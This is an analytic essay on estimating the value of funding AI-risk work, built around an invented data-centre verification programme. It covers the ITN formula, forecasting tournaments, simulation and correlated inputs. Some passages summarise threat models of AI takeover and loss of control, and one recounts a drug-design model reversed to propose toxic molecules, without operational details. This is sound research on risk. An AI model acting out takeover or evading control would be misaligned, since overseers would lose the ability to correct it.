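### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Tracing a chain takes a lot of work, so a funder choosing between whole fields can't do it for every project. A common shortcut is to estimate the value of extra resources from a problem's importance (which many people call "scale"), tractability and neglectedness, or ITN. Holden Karnofsky developed this approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project to find good giving opportunities, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry. Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014.

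The funder wants to know how much good an extra dollar does. That is hard to estimate directly, but it equals the product of three ratios:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three ratios on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel and leave good done per extra dollar. The formula is therefore true by definition. It is useful because people often find the three ratios easier to estimate than good done per dollar. Neglectedness is the easiest, since it depends only on current spending. An extra million dollars is a 10 per cent increase for a field that has 10 million and a 0.1 per cent increase for one that has a billion.

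The formula applies to the verification programme if the problem is defined as the lack of trustworthy tools. With a 0.3 chance of an attempt at agreement and a one-point cut in risk if the tools are there, solving the whole problem would reduce risk by an expected 0.3 points, or 0.003 points for each per cent solved. If the field already spends 10 million dollars and another 10 million would solve a tenth of the problem (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1), then each 1 per cent increase in resources solves 0.1 per cent of the problem. Each million dollars is a 10 per cent increase, so it reduces risk by 0.003 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.003 points, and the whole programme reduces it by 0.03 points, as before. If the field already spent 100 million and doubling that still solved a tenth of the problem, the same grant would do a tenth as much good.

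Because problems differ so much, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* converts each factor into a score on which two extra points mean ten times as much. By the guide's figures, annual spending is about 300 billion dollars on global health and under 100 million on factory farming, which makes factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected. People can then add scores instead of multiplying factors. The verification problem gets about 13 for scale, 6 for tractability and 8 for neglectedness, a total of 27, which on the guide's conversion table means one extra person would lower existential risk by roughly 0.0003 points. The chain gives the same answer, because the guide counts 10 million dollars as equivalent to 100 full-time staff. The match only confirms the arithmetic, since both calculations use the same invented inputs. 80,000 Hours also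 warns that its conversions are extremely approximate.

Most of the trouble with the formula comes from defining the problem more broadly for some factors than for others. 80,000 Hours notes that a narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one because people pick out the promising part, so malaria will look more pressing than global health. That is fine as long as all three factors refer to malaria.

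*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a LessWrong post by Lizka about back-of-the-envelope calculations, describes a mistake that is easy to make. Someone who wants to improve decision-making in institutions might measure scale by how much better the world would be if all key institutions were saner, but measure neglectedness by counting only the few people who work under that label, forgetting everyone else who makes institutions saner.

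Lizka also shows how to inflate a score without changing the project. Suppose the problem is to vaccinate 100 people, and an advocate redefines it to include another 100,000 in a war zone whom almost nobody can reach. Scale goes up about a thousandfold and neglectedness hardly changes. If the advocate then assumes that tractability never varies by more than a factor of 100, the problem looks at least ten times as promising, though the money would still go to the same 100 people.

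This is a problem for MacAskill and Trammell's case for improving the future after survival, which relies on the problem's great scale and on tractability not varying much. Lizka gives the example of allocating resources in space, an enormous problem most of which no one can currently affect. If work done today can affect only a small part of a problem, its value shouldn't be estimated from the scale of the whole. A funder can avoid this difficulty by estimating what a particular project would do, which again requires a causal chain. The formula is safer for choosing which fields to examine more closely, especially when they are similar in kind and breadth.

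### Effects that last

The chain for the verification tools ends in a change to the probability of survival. Other chains end in a law, a norm or an institution, and the modeller then has to ask how long it will last and whether it would have come about anyway. In *The Significance Persistence Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) propose calculating the value of such an action as the product of significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is the average value that the new state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time during which the state of affairs wouldn't have existed without the action.

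*Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022) illustrates significance and persistence with choices that the city of Oslo might make. Free flu vaccines and snow sculptures both matter for one winter, but the vaccines matter more, so they have greater significance. Stone sculptures have greater persistence than snow ones. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* illustrates contingency by contrasting *Jane Eyre*, which nobody would have written if Charlotte Brontë hadn't, with the extinction of the glyptodonts, large relatives of the armadillo. If the hunters who killed the last glyptodonts had spared them, other hunters would probably have killed them later.

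Contingency often matters more than persistence. For example, a campaign might win a law that adds 2 units of value a year for 50 years, for a total of 100. Without the campaign, parliament would have passed the same law ten years later, and it would have ended on the same date. Only ten of the 50 years are due to the campaign, so contingency is 0.2 and the campaign is worth 2 × 50 × 0.2 = 20. If the law lasted 1,000 years instead, persistence would be twenty times as great, but contingency would fall to 0.01. The campaign would still be worth 20, because it would still bring the law forward by only a decade. Nick Laing offered the abolition of slavery and other reforms as proof that people can improve the future. Even if those reforms last for millennia, a modeller would want to know how much later they would have happened otherwise.

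The campaign is worth more if the opportunity would otherwise have been lost. Suppose that, without the campaign, a rival law worth nothing would have been adopted in place of the good one within those ten years and become impossible to repeal. Then contingency is 1, and the campaign is worth 2 × 1,000 = 2,000. An action therefore has a large, lasting effect only if its result persists and nobody could have done the same thing later.

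Persistence also multiplies harm. A modeller who treats the factors separately can miss this, because bad arrangements may be the ones that last. Suppose a new institution has an even chance of adding 1 unit a year for 10 years or subtracting 1 unit a year for 100. Averaging the two yearly effects gives zero, and multiplying zero by any duration still gives zero, but the expected value is (10 − 100)/2 = −45 units. An institution can also continue after it stops being useful. Jakob mentions ScotsCare, a charity from MacAskill's book. Its founders wanted to help Scots in London when they were poor and faced discrimination, and it still helps Scots there now that neither is true.

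One remedy is to limit persistence. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, particularly where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems or the use of resources in space. It cites the precedent of Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary nature of the first terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join.

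MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder designed their framework to be used with the formula for whole problems, where it can supply the estimate of scale. In their introduction on the EA Forum, they say that some situations may call for a different framework.

### What can wait for more capable AI

Some work isn't worth doing now because somebody will soon be able to do it far better. AI takes this worry to an extreme. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI capable of replacing human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They then consider the objection that the only preparation worth doing today is giving AI the right goals. On this view, if superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) has the wrong goals, it will take over and nothing else will matter. If it has the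 right goals, people can ask it to solve their other problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today helps only the patients who need them before then. Nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences will probably come late in the process, so they see limited value in preparing for these now, beyond having a few people learn about them.

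Other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and superintelligence could not fix this later because the same group would control it. Sometimes people can postpone a problem instead of solving it early. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now, which would leave time to get better advice on how to divide those systems.

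The chance to influence a problem can also come well before the problem itself. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Precedents like these have high persistence, and also high contingency if nobody reopens them.

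Time lags have a similar effect. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much, since people would still have to agree. Politicians and chief executives typically stay in office for years, so whoever is in charge when the technology arrives may have taken office well before. People also need time to learn enough to understand the advice they get. Officials who can't use advanced AI because of procurement rules, or who don't trust it, won't benefit from it however good it is.

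Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because a winner has no reason to share. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. The expected share is the same either way, so a country would prefer the guarantee only if it valued the first 20 per cent more than a later 20 per cent. That seems likely when the alternative is losing its independence. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making promises to share credible is very hard, although AI might help with that as well. This seems to be the weakest of their examples, because a winner that could take everything could probably also break its promise.

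All of this affects the baseline in a model, because the "somebody else" who might do the work later can be an AI system. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of solving some problem today, and later AI would have a 90 per cent chance of solving it. The project makes a difference only if it succeeds and the AI would have failed, so its chance of making a difference is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If there is also a 40 per cent chance that the opportunity closes before the AI arrives, the AI's chance of solving the problem falls to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent, and the project's chance of making a difference rises to 0.1 × 0.46, or 4.6 per cent. Both figures assume that the project's success and the AI's success are independent. But people today would almost certainly fail to solve a problem that superintelligence could not solve, so the 1 per cent is too high and the real gap between the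 two figures is wider.

Deferring work also means trusting whoever does it later. Convergence Analysis, a research group, asks whether those later people would act in ways we'd endorse, as one of its "crucial questions" about improving the long-term future. It is harder to assume they would if a small group may control the AI by then.

The argument affects what the 10 million dollar programme should buy. AI systems may soon write most of the software for analysing computing records, and do it better than the programme's engineers could, so that part can probably wait. Installing equipment in data centres, training inspectors and persuading rival governments to trust the results take much longer and have to be well under way before negotiations begin. If the 0.5 chance that nobody else would have built the tools in time is close to right, that is mostly because of these slower jobs.

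## Where the numbers come from and how uncertain they are

The figures for the verification programme are invented, but a funder considering a real programme would want to know where each figure came from. Modellers take their inputs from records of similar cases, expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and their own judgement. The first three also depend on judgement, because somebody has to decide which cases are similar and whom to ask.

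### Counting past cases

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. To estimate the chance that governments attempt an agreement on AI, a modeller might list ten dangerous technologies and find that governments tried to negotiate limits on three of them, which gives the 0.3 in the example. A critic might accept this history but argue that five of the ten are too unlike AI to count, because no army was ever interested in them. Dropping those five leaves three out of five, or 0.6.

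Base rates are less useful for the last link in the chain, the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, because no AI system has ever caused one. Laplace's rule of succession is an old way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. After n years without the event, it puts the chance of it happening in the next year at 1/(n + 2). The result depends almost entirely on the start date. Counting from the first AI conference, in 1956, gives 70 years without a catastrophe and a chance of 1.4 per cent, while counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives about four years and 17 per cent.

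In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that analysts haven't imagined many of the ways AI could cause a disaster. An estimate based only on past events gives anything that hasn't happened yet a probability of zero. They propose borrowing a method from terrorism insurance in the United States. The government there requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. One team would write equally detailed scenarios of AI disasters, and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to work independently, presumably because people who spend weeks writing a vivid story find it easier to believe. The resulting figures are still judgements, but they come from people who price rare losses for a living,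 and the detail in the scenarios makes implausible steps easier to spot.

### Asking experts and forecasters

Surveys of AI researchers are the most familiar source. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median date researchers gave for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The review leaves open whether the researchers were learning from recent progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, a range that includes the 24 years between 2023 and 2047. Answers also depend on how the questions are worded and who chooses to reply.

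The most thorough attempt to put numbers on existential risk is probably the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 people from June to October. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events within the next year or two.

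Participants went through four stages, working first alone and then in teams. They wrote out their reasons and could win money for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Since nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about years after 2030, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. An EA Forum post by FRI and Rose Hadshar reports these median forecasts for AI:

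| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10 per cent of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

"Extinction" here means fewer than 5,000 people left alive, which is narrower than existential catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to seize power permanently but keep humans alive would give low answers to all three questions while believing existential risk is high.

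The estimates in the middle row differ so much that the verification model does not work with the lower one. Tools cannot cut the risk by one percentage point if the risk is only 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median for extinction. A modeller who started from the experts' 3 per cent could treat the one-point cut as a one-third reduction in risk. Applied to 0.38 per cent, that reduction is about 0.13 points, and the programme would be worth about 0.004 points instead of 0.03.

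Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

Four months of argument didn't close the gap either. In the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners do. They think participants more likely looked for confirmation of what they already believed, especially on questions where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant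 future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

The makeup of the expert group is another reason not to take its figures at face value. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Another commenter points out that 51 per cent of experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a fraction of the participants.

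The superforecasters' figures could also be fragile because of how the questions were worded. When FRI asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates fell about a millionfold. An FRI employee replied that tournament participants were probably less susceptible, because the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems right, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

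Some of the tournament's most useful answers for an opportunity model were about how to allocate resources. FRI asked people how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though they disagreed eightfold about the threat it posed and the superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters may have thought that AI safety was short of money for its size.

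### Checking the forecasts against events

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. The clearest miss in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concerns AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three about tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

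Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did much better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they did no better than simple rules that assume nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Such rules do well when most questions are about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

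The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-range risks, including extinction, were all close to zero. Those who did best at reciprocal scoring did give lower risk estimates, but most of the superforecasters' advantage at this came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who talk to each other a lot.

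Waiting won't soon show which forecast is right, because both put the risk so low that humanity's survival would be only weak evidence for one over the other. Suppose someone in 2022 thought it equally likely that the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent or the experts' 3 per cent was the right risk of extinction by AI by 2100. Survival until then would have a probability of 99.62 per cent under the first estimate and 97 per cent under the second, so it should raise that person's confidence in the superforecasters from 50 per cent to 99.62/(99.62 + 97), or 50.7 per cent. Survival until 2030 would raise it to about 50.005 per cent. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), published a few months before the tournament began, explained that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good short-term stand-ins for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

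The results of short-range forecasts are some evidence about the early steps in a chain of events. Forecasters who were surprised by the speed of AI progress should expect dangerous systems sooner, which makes a programme that needs ten years to deliver look worse. But whether such systems would kill everyone is a separate question, and nobody has a track record of predicting that.

Short-range results also support asking several people and combining their answers. The median forecast in the tournament was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. For very uncertain quantities, though, it matters how the answers are combined. If five colleagues think the verification tools would cut the risk by 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 10 percentage points, the median is 0.5 and the mean is 2.56. Someone who trusted all five equally and wanted an expected value would need the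 mean, most of which comes from the estimate of 10.

### The expert panel since 2025

FRI runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that asks the same people for new forecasts every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. On questions that let people express uncertainty, 51 per cent of the total variance came from disagreement between experts and 49 per cent from each expert's own uncertainty. A modeller who looked only at the spread of the experts' best guesses would therefore miss about half of the variance.

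A forecast can easily be misread when it is put into a model, as one of the early results shows. The panel's first report said the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked people to predict what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality in 2030. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* explained, someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote may well think the candidate is almost certain to win. FRI corrected the wording. Anyone who had already used 0.23 in a causal chain as the probability of rapid progress would have been mistaken, because the survey hadn't asked experts for that probability.

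The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the April and May 2026 round, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as they do.

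The same round included a forecast of how well AI models would perform on software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was just short of the forecast with more than seven months of the year left, so the panel may turn out to have underestimated AI progress here too.

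The next round, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance that AI directly causes one by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. To combine these into a single figure, the modeller has to supply the probability of each scenario. With a 25 per cent chance of rapid progress, and everything else treated as slow, the result is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 per cent. To estimate the chance of existential catastrophe, the modeller would also need the chance that such a disaster is permanent, which the survey didn't cover.

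### Monte Carlo simulation

Because these sources are so rough, it is usually better to give each input as a range. Monte Carlo simulation turns the ranges for the inputs into a range for the result. A computer picks a random value for each input, choosing likelier values more often, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The average of the 10,000 results is the expected value, and the middle one is the median. Removing the lowest 500 and the highest 500 leaves the 90 per cent range.

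In the illustrative programme, the 0.03 percentage points is already an average, because there is a 97 per cent chance that the programme makes no difference. The simulation deals with another kind of uncertainty, which is what the average would be if the modeller knew the right inputs. Suppose it follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. This shape suits a product of uncertain factors, because errors in the factors multiply. The mean stays at 0.03, and sigma, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, is 1.5. Then:

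median = 0.03 × e^(−1.5²/2) ≈ 0.01 percentage points

90 per cent range = median × e^(±1.645 × 1.5) ≈ 0.0008 to 0.11 percentage points

The top of the range is about 140 times the bottom. The mean, 0.03 points, is three times the median because the true figure can fall below the median by at most 0.01 points but can exceed it by ten times that, and these large values raise the mean. The most favourable tenth of cases supply nearly 60 per cent of it. The chance that the true figure is above 0.03 is only about 23 per cent, and a funder who pays for 0.03 will more likely than not get much less.

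Admitting more uncertainty can make a project look better. If the modeller keeps the median at 0.01 and raises sigma from 1.5 to 2, the mean rises from 0.03 to 0.07, even with no new evidence in the programme's favour. So it's worth checking whether a large expected value comes from the typical case or from a wide guess about the extremes.

A commenter on *Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* asks why anyone needs simulation to multiply a few random quantities, when one could calculate the answer directly. Direct calculation works when all the quantities are lognormal, so the figures above didn't need simulation. But probabilities can't exceed 1 and a lognormal has no upper limit, so a careful modeller would use other distributions for most of the links. The product then has no simple formula, and simulation is usually the easiest method, though it adds some error. With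 sigma at 1.5, the average of 100 runs is typically off by about 29 per cent, and the average of 10,000 by about 3 per cent.

### Inputs that move together

The simplest Monte Carlo model draws each input independently. This is often wrong, even when each probability is conditional on the earlier ones, because the modeller's errors may share a cause. For example, someone who has underestimated how much governments fear AI has probably underestimated both the chance of an agreement and how much a working agreement would reduce the risk.

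Suppose two inputs are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, so each averages 0.3. If they are independent, their expected product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they are always both high or both low, it is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. If one is high exactly when the other is low, it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The expected product differs across the three cases even though the averages are the same.

The effect grows with the number of links. The sigma of 1.5 for the whole chain could come from four independent lognormal inputs, each with a sigma of 0.75. If the logarithms of every pair instead have a modest correlation of 0.2, the median stays at 0.01, but the mean roughly doubles to 0.06 and the top of the 90 per cent range rises from 0.11 to 0.22. So assuming independence can make the range too narrow and the mean too low, with no visible sign of the error in the model's output.

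Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs cause the spread in the result. The modeller moves one input from the bottom of its range to the top, keeps the others at their central values and records how much the result changes. The ranges below are illustrative, like the rest of the example.

| Input | Range | Resulting reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Governments attempt an agreement | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.01 to 0.06 points |
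| Usable tools arrive in time | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.015 to 0.06 points |
| Nobody else would have built them | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.012 to 0.048 points |
| The tools cut the risk | 0.1 to 3 points | 0.003 to 0.09 points |

Varying the last input changes the result thirtyfold, while varying any of the others changes it only four to sixfold. Better evidence on how much an agreement reduces the risk would therefore narrow the estimate a lot, while interviewing more engineers about delivery dates would do little. Whether the research is worth funding depends on its value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Varying one input at a time never tests the case in which all four are low together, which drawing them independently also misses.

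### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram adds shared causes to the model. Each uncertain quantity, decision or outcome is a node, and an arrow links one node to another that it affects. For the verification programme, a node for "how much governments fear AI" would have arrows to the chance of an agreement, the chance that other teams build the tools, and the size of the cut in risk. The computer first samples a level of fear, then samples the other inputs based on that level, so they vary together without anyone having to guess a correlation.

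The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) built one of the largest diagrams of this kind and published a summary report in 2022. The project extended an earlier diagram of disagreements about AI by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. David Manheim, the critic of attempts to improve the future after survival, co-wrote the report. The diagram starts with general beliefs about intelligence, such as how much people can learn about AI from the evolution of the brain. These feed into a part on the possible routes to very capable AI, which feeds into another on how fast such systems would improve and whether one could pull far ahead of the rest. Further parts cover whether trained systems develop goals of their own and whether safety research would prevent or correct this. The diagram ends with the ways people could lose control of AI.

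MTAIR's software accepts probabilities, but its main product is the model's structure rather than a headline estimate of the risk. A funder can use it to locate disagreements. Two people who put the risk at 1 and 30 per cent can go through the nodes and find, for instance, that they differ mostly about how suddenly AI will improve and hardly at all about whether safety research works. To bring their estimates closer together, they would then need evidence on sudden improvement. The drawback is that a diagram with hundreds of nodes needs hundreds of conditional probabilities, which few people can supply with any confidence.

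Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of that work by surveying experts. They described the future of AI along 14 dimensions, such as how fast it improves and how strongly countries compete, with three or four possible conditions for each, which gives about 15 million combinations. Experts rated each condition separately for likelihood and impact. After pairs of contradictory conditions were removed, the model scored each remaining pair by averaging the ratings of its two conditions. Averaging keeps the survey short, but it can't show whether one condition makes another more likely, and a causal chain needs those links.

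In 2026 another group began comparing well-known published scenarios to map the first claim on which they differ. *AI as Normal Technology* describes society absorbing AI slowly, while *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing influence as competition pushes institutions to rely on AI. In the group's map, these two first diverge over whether defensive AI becomes stronger than offensive AI.

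The method depends on breaking vague claims into parts that people can check. For example, "humans remain in the loop" becomes five claims: that a person has a place in the decision chain, gets the necessary information, has time to act, has the authority to refuse, and changes the outcome by refusing. The maps so far are illustrations, to which the group plans to add forecasts. The group also recognises the danger of splitting claims too finely, which Arbital's entry on multiple stages describes too. For funders, the method's promise is that they could test one project against several scenarios. The verification tools, for instance, would help if a few large data centres trained all the most powerful AI, but might achieve nothing if developers could train it on scattered hardware.

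### A model across causes

MTAIR covers one danger in detail, while Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* compares projects across global health, animal welfare and existential risk, including research projects meant to find better options in each field. Users choose a type of project and supply a probability distribution for every input. The tool then runs a Monte Carlo simulation and returns a distribution of the good done for the money. Rethink Priorities says the main aim is to show how the choice of inputs leads to uncertainty about the results, a more modest aim than finding the best cause.

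One user gave an AI safety project a 97.3 per cent chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70 per cent chance that the effect is good and a 30 per cent chance that it is bad, with a bad effect 30 per cent as large as a good one. The expected value is then 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.6 per cent of the value of a success. Doubling either the 2.7 per cent chance of an effect or the value of a success would double the expected value. The value of a success depends on how large and how long one expects the future to be. In 1,000 simulation runs, the project has an effect in only about 27, so by chance alone the average is typically off by about a quarter.

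The user was less interested in that average than in the estimates under risk-averse attitudes, which give extra weight to bad outcomes. The possibility of doing harm reduced the expected value by only an eighth, but it made the estimate negative under nearly all of these attitudes.

Rethink Priorities has since used its research on comparing causes to launch the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its modelling covers uncertainty about AI, how much different animals matter, how much to discount the future, how to treat risk and how to combine conflicting ethical views. Most of these inputs are value judgements, which no survey or tournament can supply.

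### The optimizer's curse

Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is probably too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose a funder compares ten programmes that would each cut the risk by exactly 0.01 percentage points, using estimates whose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.005 points. The highest estimate will average about 0.018 points, but the programme the funder picks will still deliver only 0.01. With 100 programmes, the highest estimate would average about 0.023 points. The overestimate grows with the number of options and with the size of the random errors.

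The usual correction is to pull each estimate towards what one would expect of such programmes before looking at this one in particular. That expectation is the prior. The corrected figure is a weighted average:

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = variance of the prior / (variance of the prior + variance of the estimate's error)

Suppose similar programmes cut the risk by 0.006 percentage points on average, and the differences between them have the same variance as the error in the estimate for the verification tools. Then w is 0.5, and the estimate of 0.03 becomes 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.006 = 0.018 points. If the error had four times the variance of the differences between programmes, w would be 0.2 and the result would be about 0.011 points.

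The formula assumes that errors add and follow a bell-shaped distribution. When errors multiply, as in the lognormal example, the modeller should average the logarithms of the estimates instead. If 0.03 and 0.006 were both medians, averaging their logarithms with equal weights and converting back would give 0.013.

When all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, the correction lowers them without changing their order. It can change the order when some are noisier than others. For example, a verification programme's noisy estimate of 0.03 shrinks to 0.011, which puts it behind a second programme whose estimate of 0.02, with a w of 0.8, shrinks to 0.017. The correction counts against long-range projects in particular. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* estimates empirically how uncertainty grows as forecasts reach further ahead, and uses the result to show why someone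 might give longer-term estimates less and less weight.

The prior is the weak point of this correction, because nobody has measured how much any programme reduced existential risk. A funder of medical research could base a prior on how well the last hundred drugs did, but here the 0.006 is another judgement. Someone who expected such programmes to achieve 0.0006 on average would correct the same estimate to 0.015. The correction is still worth making, because leaving it out amounts to assuming the estimate has no error.

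## Weighing benefits against the harm an action may do

So far, the model of the verification programme has assumed that the tools either lower the risk of catastrophe or do nothing, but they could also raise it. A government might pass every inspection while training a forbidden system at a site the inspectors don't know about, and rivals who trust the result might relax. Or a spy might use the inspection records to find out where a country trains its most powerful systems.

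Downside risk is the chance that an action meant to help does harm, together with the size of that harm. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, this risk is greatest in new fields where people can't easily tell whether they are succeeding and must coordinate groups with conflicting interests. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours considers global health relatively safe, and policy on transformative AI perhaps the riskiest area it recommends.

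### How well-meant work does harm

Much knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can help people do both good and harm. Drug designers, for instance, use AI models that propose new molecules and penalise any that look toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, recounts how one group reversed the scoring so that the model favoured toxic molecules. Within hours it had produced thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. The group made none of them and published the result as a warning, without the operational details. A member of the group's company had presented the work at a conference in 2021, and *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* suggests that an invitation to speak there often prompts researchers to think about misuse.

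The same problem arises outside chemistry. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen's own example is technology that connects brains to computers, which might help people resist a hostile AI but would also create new opportunities for misuse.

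A safeguard can do harm by giving false assurance, which makes people less careful or stops them from looking for something better. 80,000 Hours imagines a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian, so a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance doesn't. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a real case of misplaced confidence. When critics challenged scientists who were giving flu viruses dangerous new abilities in order to study them, the scientists pointed to internal reviews and to reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Those checks developed around ordinary projects, and Armstrong sees no reason to think they can handle a small chance of an enormous disaster. He doesn't claim that the reviews led to an accident.

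People can also start or speed up a race by trying not to lose it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount this case in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, but think it is perhaps too soon to say whether he made a mistake.

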